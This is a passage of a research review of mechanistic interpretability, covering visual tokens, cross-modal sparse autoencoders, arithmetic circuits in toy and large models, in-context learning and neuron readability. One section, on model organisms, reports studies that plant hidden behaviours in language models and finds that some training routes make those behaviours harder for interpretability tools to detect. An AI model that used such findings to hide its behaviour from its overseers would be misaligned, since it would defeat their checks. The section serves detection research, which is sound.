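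The gain comes from the best of many candidate pairs of layers, so it could look larger than it is. The procedure also gives the model extra computation. A control with text prompts partly addresses both concerns, since it produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases.

### Reading visual tokens with tools built for text

If visual tokens come to resemble text, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text might explain them. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, attached CLIP's image network to a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model was unchanged, they could use SAEs already trained on its text activations. In early layers, these SAEs reconstructed visual tokens poorly and activated too many latents. The fit became good around layer 18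 of 26, where the labels of the most active latents also began to match the image.

This pattern does not hold in every model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it again in two Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the visual tokens did not fit the text SAEs at any layer. When they added the SAEs' reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, visual tokens fit from the first layer in all three models. With one vision encoder and the smaller Gemma model, this change also roughly tripled the share of images for which a top latent's label matched something visible.

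The extra training also made the labels useful for changing the model's descriptions. When Kravets and colleagues altered the latents at an object's location, the descriptions scored 1.43 out of 2 for removing the object and 1.46 for replacing it with another, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 without the extra training. This is strong evidence that the new visual tokens use the text latents, but the researchers trained this model to be readable, so the result does not explain how an existing model processes images.

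Krojer and colleagues suggest that existing models are more readable than these results imply. One standard tool, the *logit lens*, multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix to see which words score highest. On average across 15 vision-language models, it gave a sensible description for only 24% of visual tokens. Comparing visual tokens with the model's input vectors for single words worked for 32%. Krojer and colleagues instead compared them with activations that the language model produces for words in whole sentences, taken from about three million image captions, and this worked for 68%.

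Early visual tokens often best matched text activations from much later layers. In one model, visual tokens entering the first layer most resembled text from layer 8. This may explain part of the poor fit in early layers, because Venhoff and colleagues used an SAE for the same layer as the visual token. Nikankin and colleagues also compared only matching layers. Such comparisons could miss readable content in a visual token if it doesn't resemble text from the same layer.

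The 68% comes from a lenient test, though. A language model judged the five closest words for each token and accepted the token if any of them described the patch, was related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. Two larger models from other developers reached only 33–35%. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions predict what a model does with a token.

Tracing whole circuits is harder still. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced each MLP in Gemma-3-4B with a *transcoder*, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce the MLP's output. They traced how some images led to particular answers, and found that features combining visual and verbal content appeared only in higher layers. But they describe activations on image tokens as opaque, and relied on human experts and maps of the vision encoder's attention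 to interpret them.

### Latents that respond to one modality

CLIP and similar models map images and captions into one vector space, so a single SAE can be trained on both. Ideally, one latent would respond to dogs in both images and captions. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) trained SAEs on four models and found that almost all latents were active mainly on images or mainly on text. This pattern was even stronger among the latents that contribute most to reconstruction.

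Many of these latents still came in related pairs. To find them, the researchers calculated a *bridge score* for each pair:

bridge(i, j) = E[zᵢzⱼ] · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The score multiplies two factors. The first is the average product of latent i's strength on an image and latent j's strength on its caption, and the second is the cosine similarity of their dictionary entries. The score is high if the latents are active on matching images and captions and point in similar directions. For example, an image latent for surfboards had high scores with a group of text latents for related descriptions.

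A latent can respond to only one modality even when its direction has little to do with modality. Suppose dog photographs typically score 0.8 along a "dog" direction and captions about dogs score 0.6. If the SAE keeps only scores above 0.7, the latent will look like an image latent, even though captions contain the same feature slightly more weakly. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents can have the same effect.

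The choice of SAE can also change how many latents look shared. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) added a small term to the loss that rewards the SAE for activating the same latents for an image and its caption. In six models, most latents then responded to both modalities, and reconstruction error barely changed. A few strong latents still responded to only one modality. Removing these nearly closed the modality gap and hardly affected the matching of images with captions in five of the models, though matching worsened more in the smaller of two CLIP models. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared latents connect images and text, contrary to the account based on bridges.

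*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a concept shared by images and text can have a different direction in each. Lee, Kwon and colleagues trained separate SAEs on image vectors and text vectors, then paired latents that were active on matching inputs. Even strongly related pairs usually pointed in different directions. For example, a pair for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Some of this difference may come from the SAEs, since Papadimitriou and colleagues found that repeated training on the same vectors gives different dictionary entries for rarely used latents.

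If the image and text directions do differ, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by splitting the concept into two latents, which can reconstruct both directions perfectly. A single shared latent does best when it points halfway between them, which leaves a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length unexplained in each modality, where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. For baseball, that fraction is 21%. Lee and colleagues proved that minimising reconstruction error favours separate latents if features are sparse enough and the dictionary is large enough.

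They therefore kept the two SAEs separate and matched their latents afterwards. On CLIP, they tested how often they could pick the right caption for an image from its latents, and compared their method with a single SAE and with two losses that encourage sharing. The second loss comes from *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026).

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first |
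|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% |
| One SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' loss | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| One SAE with the group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% |

SAEs trained with the group-sparse loss classified images slightly more accurately than matched SAEs, at 26.6% against 25.1%. Dhimoïla and colleagues' loss did worse here than in their own experiments, but the two teams used different SAE designs, training data and measures. Lee and colleagues matched images with captions using only the latents' strengths, while Dhimoïla and colleagues used the reconstructed vectors, in which two latents with similar directions can still produce a match.

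The disagreement matters for model editing. If "dog" has separate image and text latents, removing the one found using photographs may leave the model's response to the word unchanged. Matching latents afterwards is safer for now because it doesn't require the image and text directions to be the same.

### What comes from images and what comes from mixing

The splitting of latents does not depend on anything visual. Lee and colleagues' argument applies whenever a model represents the same concept in different directions for two groups of inputs, which could be two languages, or prose and computer code. Low overlap between circuits with interchangeable parts is not specific to images either, since Makou and colleagues found it with common and rare words.

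Some problems do come from the images. Visual tokens have no words attached, and no single word in a list corresponds to a single patch of a picture, so researchers cannot line up the image and text prompts position by position for patching. A visual token may not describe its own patch either. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activated an object's latent lay on that object. With the same language model, it did 93% of the time using the DINOv2 encoder but only 20% of the time using CLIP. CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image and does little to reward keeping details in place.

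The poor fit between visual tokens and text SAEs in early layers is harder to classify. It may come from joining two separately trained networks, in which case adding a sound encoder could cause it too. But Nikankin and colleagues found separate data stages even in Gemma-3-12B, whose language model was trained with images throughout pretraining.

The swapping test could help show how much of the failure comes from adding images. Researchers could give the same models each task in English, in another language and as a picture of the English text, then swap the data stages among the three versions. If the stages worked across languages but not between typed and pictured text, the image input would be causing the failure. If they failed in both cases, a mixture of texts would be enough to cause it, even without images.

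## How richer training data changes what a model learns

A correct explanation of a small network may not apply to a larger one that gives the same answers, because the two may have learned different ways of producing them. Researchers often study a task in a tiny transformer trained only on that task, hoping that a language model trained on web text does something similar. They have done this most thoroughly for adding numbers and for learning a pattern from examples in the prompt.

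### Modular addition in a small transformer

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 10 + 5 = 3. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised the training sums, while its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

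The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents a number a as a point on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network combines the coordinates of a and b using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

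It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.

The same method works for 10 + 5 on a clock face, where each step is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5). The first identity gives 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 on the clock. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because 450° and 90° are the same point. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87.

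With modulus 113 and k = 1, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network instead used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If the circles had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with that weighted sum lowered the loss on unseen addition problems. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

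### Other algorithms and more varied data

Even networks trained on the same kind of data can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained several networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock*. Others, including one with fixed attention weights, used a different method, called the *Pizza*.

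The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 10 and 5 on a clock face, the average lies at 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450°, which is again the position of 3. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is small when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. It is 0.26 for 10 and 5, and 0 for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose average is the centre of the circle. For opposite numbers, every answer therefore gets the same score. The network used several circles, which compensated for this problem. It was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

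Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended on its width and on how much it could vary its attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even so, if a language model adds differently from a toy network, the training data may not be the only reason.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and made the data more varied. The study used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. The task was addition modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W representing the numbers. With one picture per number, a one-layer model learned the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

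With 256 pictures per number, the same design failed to learn the rule, and making it wider didn't help. It succeeded only with an MLP added before the attention layer. This MLP sorted the pictures by letter, and the new model got 94% of unseen sums right. Its activations again formed a ring with a few dominant frequencies, but this structure faded as the image took shape. From about step 20 of 50, the model could no longer correct a wrong answer and only refined the picture. The explanation from the single-picture model was still useful for the arithmetic, but it covered less of what the network did.

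Variety of language seems to cause fewer problems for interpretability methods. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studied small models trained on artificial arithmetic problems in several languages and found that a few periodic components were necessary and sufficient for modular addition in each language.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

A language model learns addition from the same text as grammar, history and much else, and it mostly needs ordinary addition. Researchers have given three accounts of how it adds.

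*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for accurate arithmetic. The paper matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those numbers.

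Several imprecise rules can together pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 130 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy did not fall further partly because the other rules could still support the right answer. On the prompts the model got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support, but there was no shortage of applicable rules.

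Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and proposed an algorithm much closer to the Clock. They found that each model represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

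The helix was fitted to GPT-J's activations for one number, and the fitted values were patched into a prompt containing a different number. This raised the logit of the correct answer for the first number by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for the nine directions in which the activations varied most. The helix also uses nine values, so it captures more of the relevant information than those directions do at the same size. It did worse than they did on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

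Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) identified the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to calculate 36 + 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model can predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

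The three accounts agree about much of the evidence. In all three, the model combines a number's approximate size with features that repeat as numbers increase, such as the last digit. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity also repeats every 10 numbers, so it fits on the helix. The first two studies also found that attention heads mainly move the numbers and MLPs do most of the calculation.

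Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about how the parts of the mechanism fit together. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a procedure that builds a representation of the sum and then reads it. Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules that each add some support to certain answers, and consider periodic features only part of the mechanism. The evidence for the helix does not settle this, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

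### Months after August

Months and weekdays offer a more direct test because they repeat in a cycle, like the numbers in modular addition. Engels and colleagues found that language models also represent them on circles. If language models compute like the toy network, they should find the month six months after August by rotating halfway round a circle of twelve months.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, calculating 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. They showed this by patching activations from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. Activations from "six months after August" made the model answer 14. Across all the month questions, the patched model gave the sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patch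 distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A rotation around a circle of twelve months would have put both at the same point.

The model calculates with circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers. A circle for the resulting month or weekday could not be found reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs at layer 18. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They form separate clusters, each calculating the sum for one period. This partly reconciles the rival accounts of addition, because a small set of neurons with simple activity patterns together compute a periodic representation of the sum.

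The difference between the algorithms shows up in the model's mistakes. The toy network needs no extra step to wrap around, but on offsets of up to one full cycle, most of Llama's errors occur when the answer wraps around. Llama got 82% of the month questions in this range right. Even on month questions it answered wrongly, such as the month twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. The fault was often in converting the sum back to a month, but someone who relied on the toy explanation would have looked for it in the addition.

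The reason Llama reuses decimal addition is less certain. One plausible reason is that its training text contains far more ordinary sums than questions about months, so it learned a general method for adding and needed only a conversion for each new use. A network trained only on modular addition has no such method. But Llama also differs from the toy network in size, architecture and how it splits text into tokens, and Feucht and colleagues did not train models that would show which of these differences, including the training data, is responsible.

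### Periodic patterns that a model may not use

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how training text affects the way a model represents numbers before using them. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing only the text. They then looked for periodic patterns in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its vector.

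Strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every version, even when the researchers replaced each number in the text with a random one, chosen according to how common each number is. But this replacement reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. The probe worked well on models trained on the original text, but much less well for remainders after division by 5 or 10 if the training passages contained at most two numbers or were very short. Swapping the numbers in one passage with those in another also reduced its accuracy substantially. The frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce the patterns, but a model needs information about how numbers occur with words and with each other to learn a representation from which the last digit is easy to read.

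A model's number vectors can show a periodic pattern even when a linear probe can't separate them by last digit, because the pattern describes averages. The average vector for numbers ending in 3 may differ from the average for numbers ending in 4, while individual vectors in the two groups overlap too much for any linear probe to separate. Fu and colleagues found this in an LSTM, an older kind of language model. Its period-10 pattern was stronger than that of a transformer trained on the same text, but the probe did no better than guessing.

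Finding the toy network's circles in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same algorithm. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including one by Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from such patterns. The criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues' overall conclusion, because they also removed the frequencies and measured the effect.

The length of the answers in arithmetic training data also affects what a model learns. When Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, the models learned circular representations if the answers were several tokens long, because they had to calculate each token as a sum modulo 1,000. With single-token answers, whether they did depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

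### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Researchers study it in small transformers using linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, y = w·x plus noise, where w changes from one prompt to the next. The prompt ends with a new x, and the model has to predict its y.

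In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can solve such problems by imitating gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). A simplified attention head can calculate exactly this sum, since it compares x with each earlier xᵢ and adds up the values yᵢ in proportion to the match. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. For x = 3, the head gives the two examples weights of 0.6 and 1.2, and predicts 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6. Small transformers trained on such prompts made predictions very close to those of gradient descent.

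What a transformer learns from this task depends on how many different rules it is trained on. Raventós and colleagues varied that number in 2023, using eight-dimensional inputs and prompts with up to 16 examples. When there were few rules, the model behaved as if it compared the prompt with each training rule and averaged the rules, giving more weight to those that fit better. For example, if the only slopes in training were 1 and 3, such a model would predict with a slope of 3 on a prompt whose examples follow a slope of 5.

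The model's behaviour changed somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 training rules (about 16,000 to 33,000). It then acted like ridge regression, a standard method that fits a new slope to the examples and shrinks it slightly towards zero, so it could handle rules it had never seen. Comparing prompts with the training rules would still have been the best strategy for the training data, but the model no longer followed it. The architecture was the same on both sides of the threshold, so this is one of the clearest cases of more diverse data changing the method a model appears to use. However, the evidence is about the model's predictions, and different internal calculations can produce the same predictions.

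Neither kind of regression is much like a prompt with a few labelled news stories. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested whether the comparison between in-context learning and gradient descent holds for LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it examples in the prompt, and separately trained it on the same examples with gradient descent. The two procedures changed its outputs in different ways. The order of the examples also affects in-context learning, whereas it doesn't affect a gradient step that uses all the examples together, because the step adds up their contributions.

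These results count against a simple equivalence between in-context learning and ordinary training. A language model could still run something like gradient descent on a small part of its activations, which need not resemble training the whole network, but the toy experiments provide no evidence that it does.

### What carries over from small models

The individual parts of explanations from toy models have carried over to language models better than the accounts of how those parts fit together. Nanda and colleagues' work led others to look for periodic representations of numbers, and in Llama these do affect the answer. But the toy network poorly predicted which periods Llama would use and where it would handle wraparound. For in-context learning, it is uncertain whether even the individual parts carry over.

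Findings about induction heads have carried over better to larger models. Researchers first described these heads in tiny transformers, and similar ones appear in much larger models. But the tiny transformers were trained on ordinary text, so the larger models differed from them much more in size than in the kind of data they learned from. This is only one case, but it suggests that a small model trained on rich data may be a better guide to a large model than a small model trained on a single puzzle.

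Biderman and colleagues warn that a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different text. They cite experiments in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical grammar rules or superficial shortcuts.

Explanations from toy models are still useful as hypotheses if researchers test them on the larger model. Feucht and colleagues knew what rotation around a circle of months would look like, so they could check for it and rule it out.

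### Planted behaviours and how easy they are to find

Researchers also use simplified training to test interpretability methods. They train a language model, called a *model organism*, to have an unusual behaviour, then check whether a method can detect it. The test is informative only if the planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one a model learns in normal training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same behaviours into models in different ways. One group of models learned eight false facts about baking cakes, another learned to favour Italian dishes when discussing food, and a third learned to mention submarines when discussing the military. They started from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and trained some copies on example conversations, some on documents that conveyed the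 behaviour indirectly, and some on pairs of better and worse responses. In the most realistic version, they added such pairs to a stage of OLMo's original training instead of training the finished model further.

A stronger behaviour is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models in each group showed their behaviour about equally often. They then tried four methods. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Steering* exaggerates whatever changed by adding the average difference between the activations of the altered and original models. The other two were the logit lens and a variant called the Jacobian lens. Sparse autoencoders gave little usable signal, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

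The way researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how easy it was to find. For activation oracles and steering, the version built into OLMo's original training was almost always the hardest or second hardest to find. Behaviours were also hard to find in "student" models, which had learned them from another model's responses. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in student models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that a student does not pick up.

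Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. This is surprising because a study published earlier in 2026 by Minder and colleagues found that this reliably made planted behaviours harder to detect, even with only one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on the OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to fall.

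One possible explanation is that dilution often weakens the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues compensated for this by matching how often the models showed the behaviour, which they say most earlier benchmarks did not do. They later found that one of their sources of unrelated text contained many duplicates, so the data they added to test dilution was less varied than intended. The results are a good reason to doubt that dilution alone makes a test realistic, but they don't show that diverse data has no effect.

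Changing the source of the relevant data had a clearer effect. The researchers retrained some of the submarine models on examples written by a language model, again matching how often the behaviour appeared. These models were generally harder to interpret than those trained on examples from existing datasets, though how much harder depended on the method. The researchers have not identified which property of the data caused this. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, the only group they tested this way.

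Rankings of training methods often changed with the behaviour, the interpretability method and the starting model, so success on one model organism is weak evidence of success on another. Most of the stronger results also required comparison with the original model. Developers looking for an unwanted behaviour that arose during normal training often have no earlier version that differs only in that behaviour.

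## The case that richer training data makes networks easier to read

Some researchers expect richer training data to make the features inside a network easier to explain, although in most of the experiments described so far it made networks harder to explain. A network trained on a few hundred examples can memorise accidental details, such as a patch of background that appears in only one of them. Nobody would think to look for such a detail, and it may have no short description. As the examples become more varied, memorising them gets harder, and the network does better by detecting things that recur in many situations, such as obstacles or names, which people usually have words for. If this argument is right, models trained on much of the web may be easier to read than the toy networks that researchers chose for their simplicity.

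### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a hypothesis and tested it. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many levels a network trains on. The network uses a single small image to choose an action and estimate its chance of completing the level.

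To find features, the researchers measured which activations influenced this estimate and looked for patterns that recurred across thousands of images. The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for visual patterns. In the third layer, the features matched objects such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. The other layers were much harder to read. The early ones seemed to contain memorised arrangements of coloured pixels, and the later ones contained mixtures of objects that the researchers could not decipher.

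The readable layer dealt with the part of the game that varied. The program randomises the layout of each level, but it uses a small set of pictures and never changes the rules. This led to the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features at some level of abstraction, such as objects, "if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough" at that level. The "only if" half rests on the argument about memorisation. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues mean the "if" half more loosely, because a feature also has to be useful for the task, but they expect it to hold very often in practice.

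To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each set size. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the network's estimate made sense. The table gives averages over both networks and, for the ratings, both researchers.

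| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Most of the rise in the ratings came after the networks could complete 90% of unseen levels.

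This is direct evidence for the hypothesis, because only the variety of the training data changed. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues still call it "highly unproven". The raters could partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the network's estimates changed, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They also disagreed a good deal. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable.

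The rating criteria may also have exaggerated the trend. Raters marked a feature down if it made background objects relevant, since the background shouldn't matter in the game. But a network that memorises levels uses the background, so it would score badly even if the raters understood exactly what it was doing.

The researchers also checked the features by editing the network. When they removed the feature for saws, the share of levels the network failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. The feature therefore worked as labeled. However, when they made the saws invisible to the unedited network, that share was 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws that they had not found.

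More variety did not always help. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues retrained the network with randomly generated pictures for the objects, and also tried adding noise to the images. They hoped to make a standard technique work, one that generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, but it still produced only featureless clouds of colour. They suspect that the network could still win by recognising small groups of pixels, so variety may help only if the task requires the network to handle it. A similar explanation might apply to the planted behaviours of the previous section, which did not become consistently harder or easier to find when researchers added unrelated text.

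Chris Olah, who guided the CoinRun project, has made a related conjecture that very simple models are easy to read, somewhat better models are harder because their concepts are only half formed, and even better models are easier again because their concepts are clearer. The CoinRun experiment can't distinguish this conjecture from the diversity hypothesis, because the networks that trained on more levels were also better at the game. The experiment doesn't convincingly show an initial fall in readability either, since the drop from 20% to 13% is small compared with the disagreement between raters. The conjecture is also hard to refute without a way to tell in advance which of these stages a model is in.

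### Unreadable neurons in an early image model

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes the much broader claim that the neurons of most networks are readable and that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the best-known evidence against this. Cammarata co-wrote the CoinRun study and now works at the AI company Goodfire.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview.

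Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer to the network's architecture and to weak interpretability tools. Designers have since changed the architecture of image models to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained the network with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

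Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most confusing neurons.

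Olah and Cammarata found another piece of evidence for superposition in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They inferred that the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons use that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. The toy model of superposition still shows that a network can pack features this way, but not that a particular image model does.

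Cammarata kept the training data the same, so the InceptionV1 result is evidence about architecture and does not test the diversity hypothesis. It does weaken the opposite claim, that rich data inevitably produces unreadable neurons, because the same photographs produced a mostly unreadable last layer in one architecture and a readable one in another.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) found that none of the newer image models it tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent ones seemed harder. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from people who saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more.

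Both results could be right. Cammarata's modified network was not among the nine that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, and the 99–100% figure is for one layer. People who see only a few example images may also miss a regularity, such as a shared V shape, that a specialist with better tools would find. A fair comparison would run the same test on Cammarata's original and modified networks, with the same kind of participants.

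### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models and contrasts it with two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

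For Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative, and each sign can have a different job. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Little of the rise from 1.7% to 90% can be confidently credited to richer training data, because the models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed as well.

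The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the researchers count. One neuron is most active on text about the Titanic, but it is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Researchers will find one function if they look only at its strongest activations, but may find several related functions if they include the weak ones. Cammarata recommends treating the 90% figure as a rough guide.

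Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things may have developed through what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model these inputs look unrelated, but a researcher who follows the neuron through training can see how one led to the next.

People can find a connection between almost any two things if they look hard enough, and following a neuron through training helps guard against this. The BERT researchers worried about the same problem when they labelled neurons from ten sentences. A connection that someone proposes only after seeing the finished neuron is weaker evidence than one that appears step by step as the neuron develops.

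Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed evidence from another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called "experts". The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass through the model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that a neuron affects the model's output mostly when it is strongly active, so a label based on strong activations describes most of the neuron's effect.

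This partly answers the criticism that the most strongly activating text reveals only a small part of a neuron's role. But the 2.9% increase in loss is an average, so weak activations could still matter a great deal in rare cases. If the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens, and their loss was otherwise typical, the loss on those tokens would nearly quadruple.

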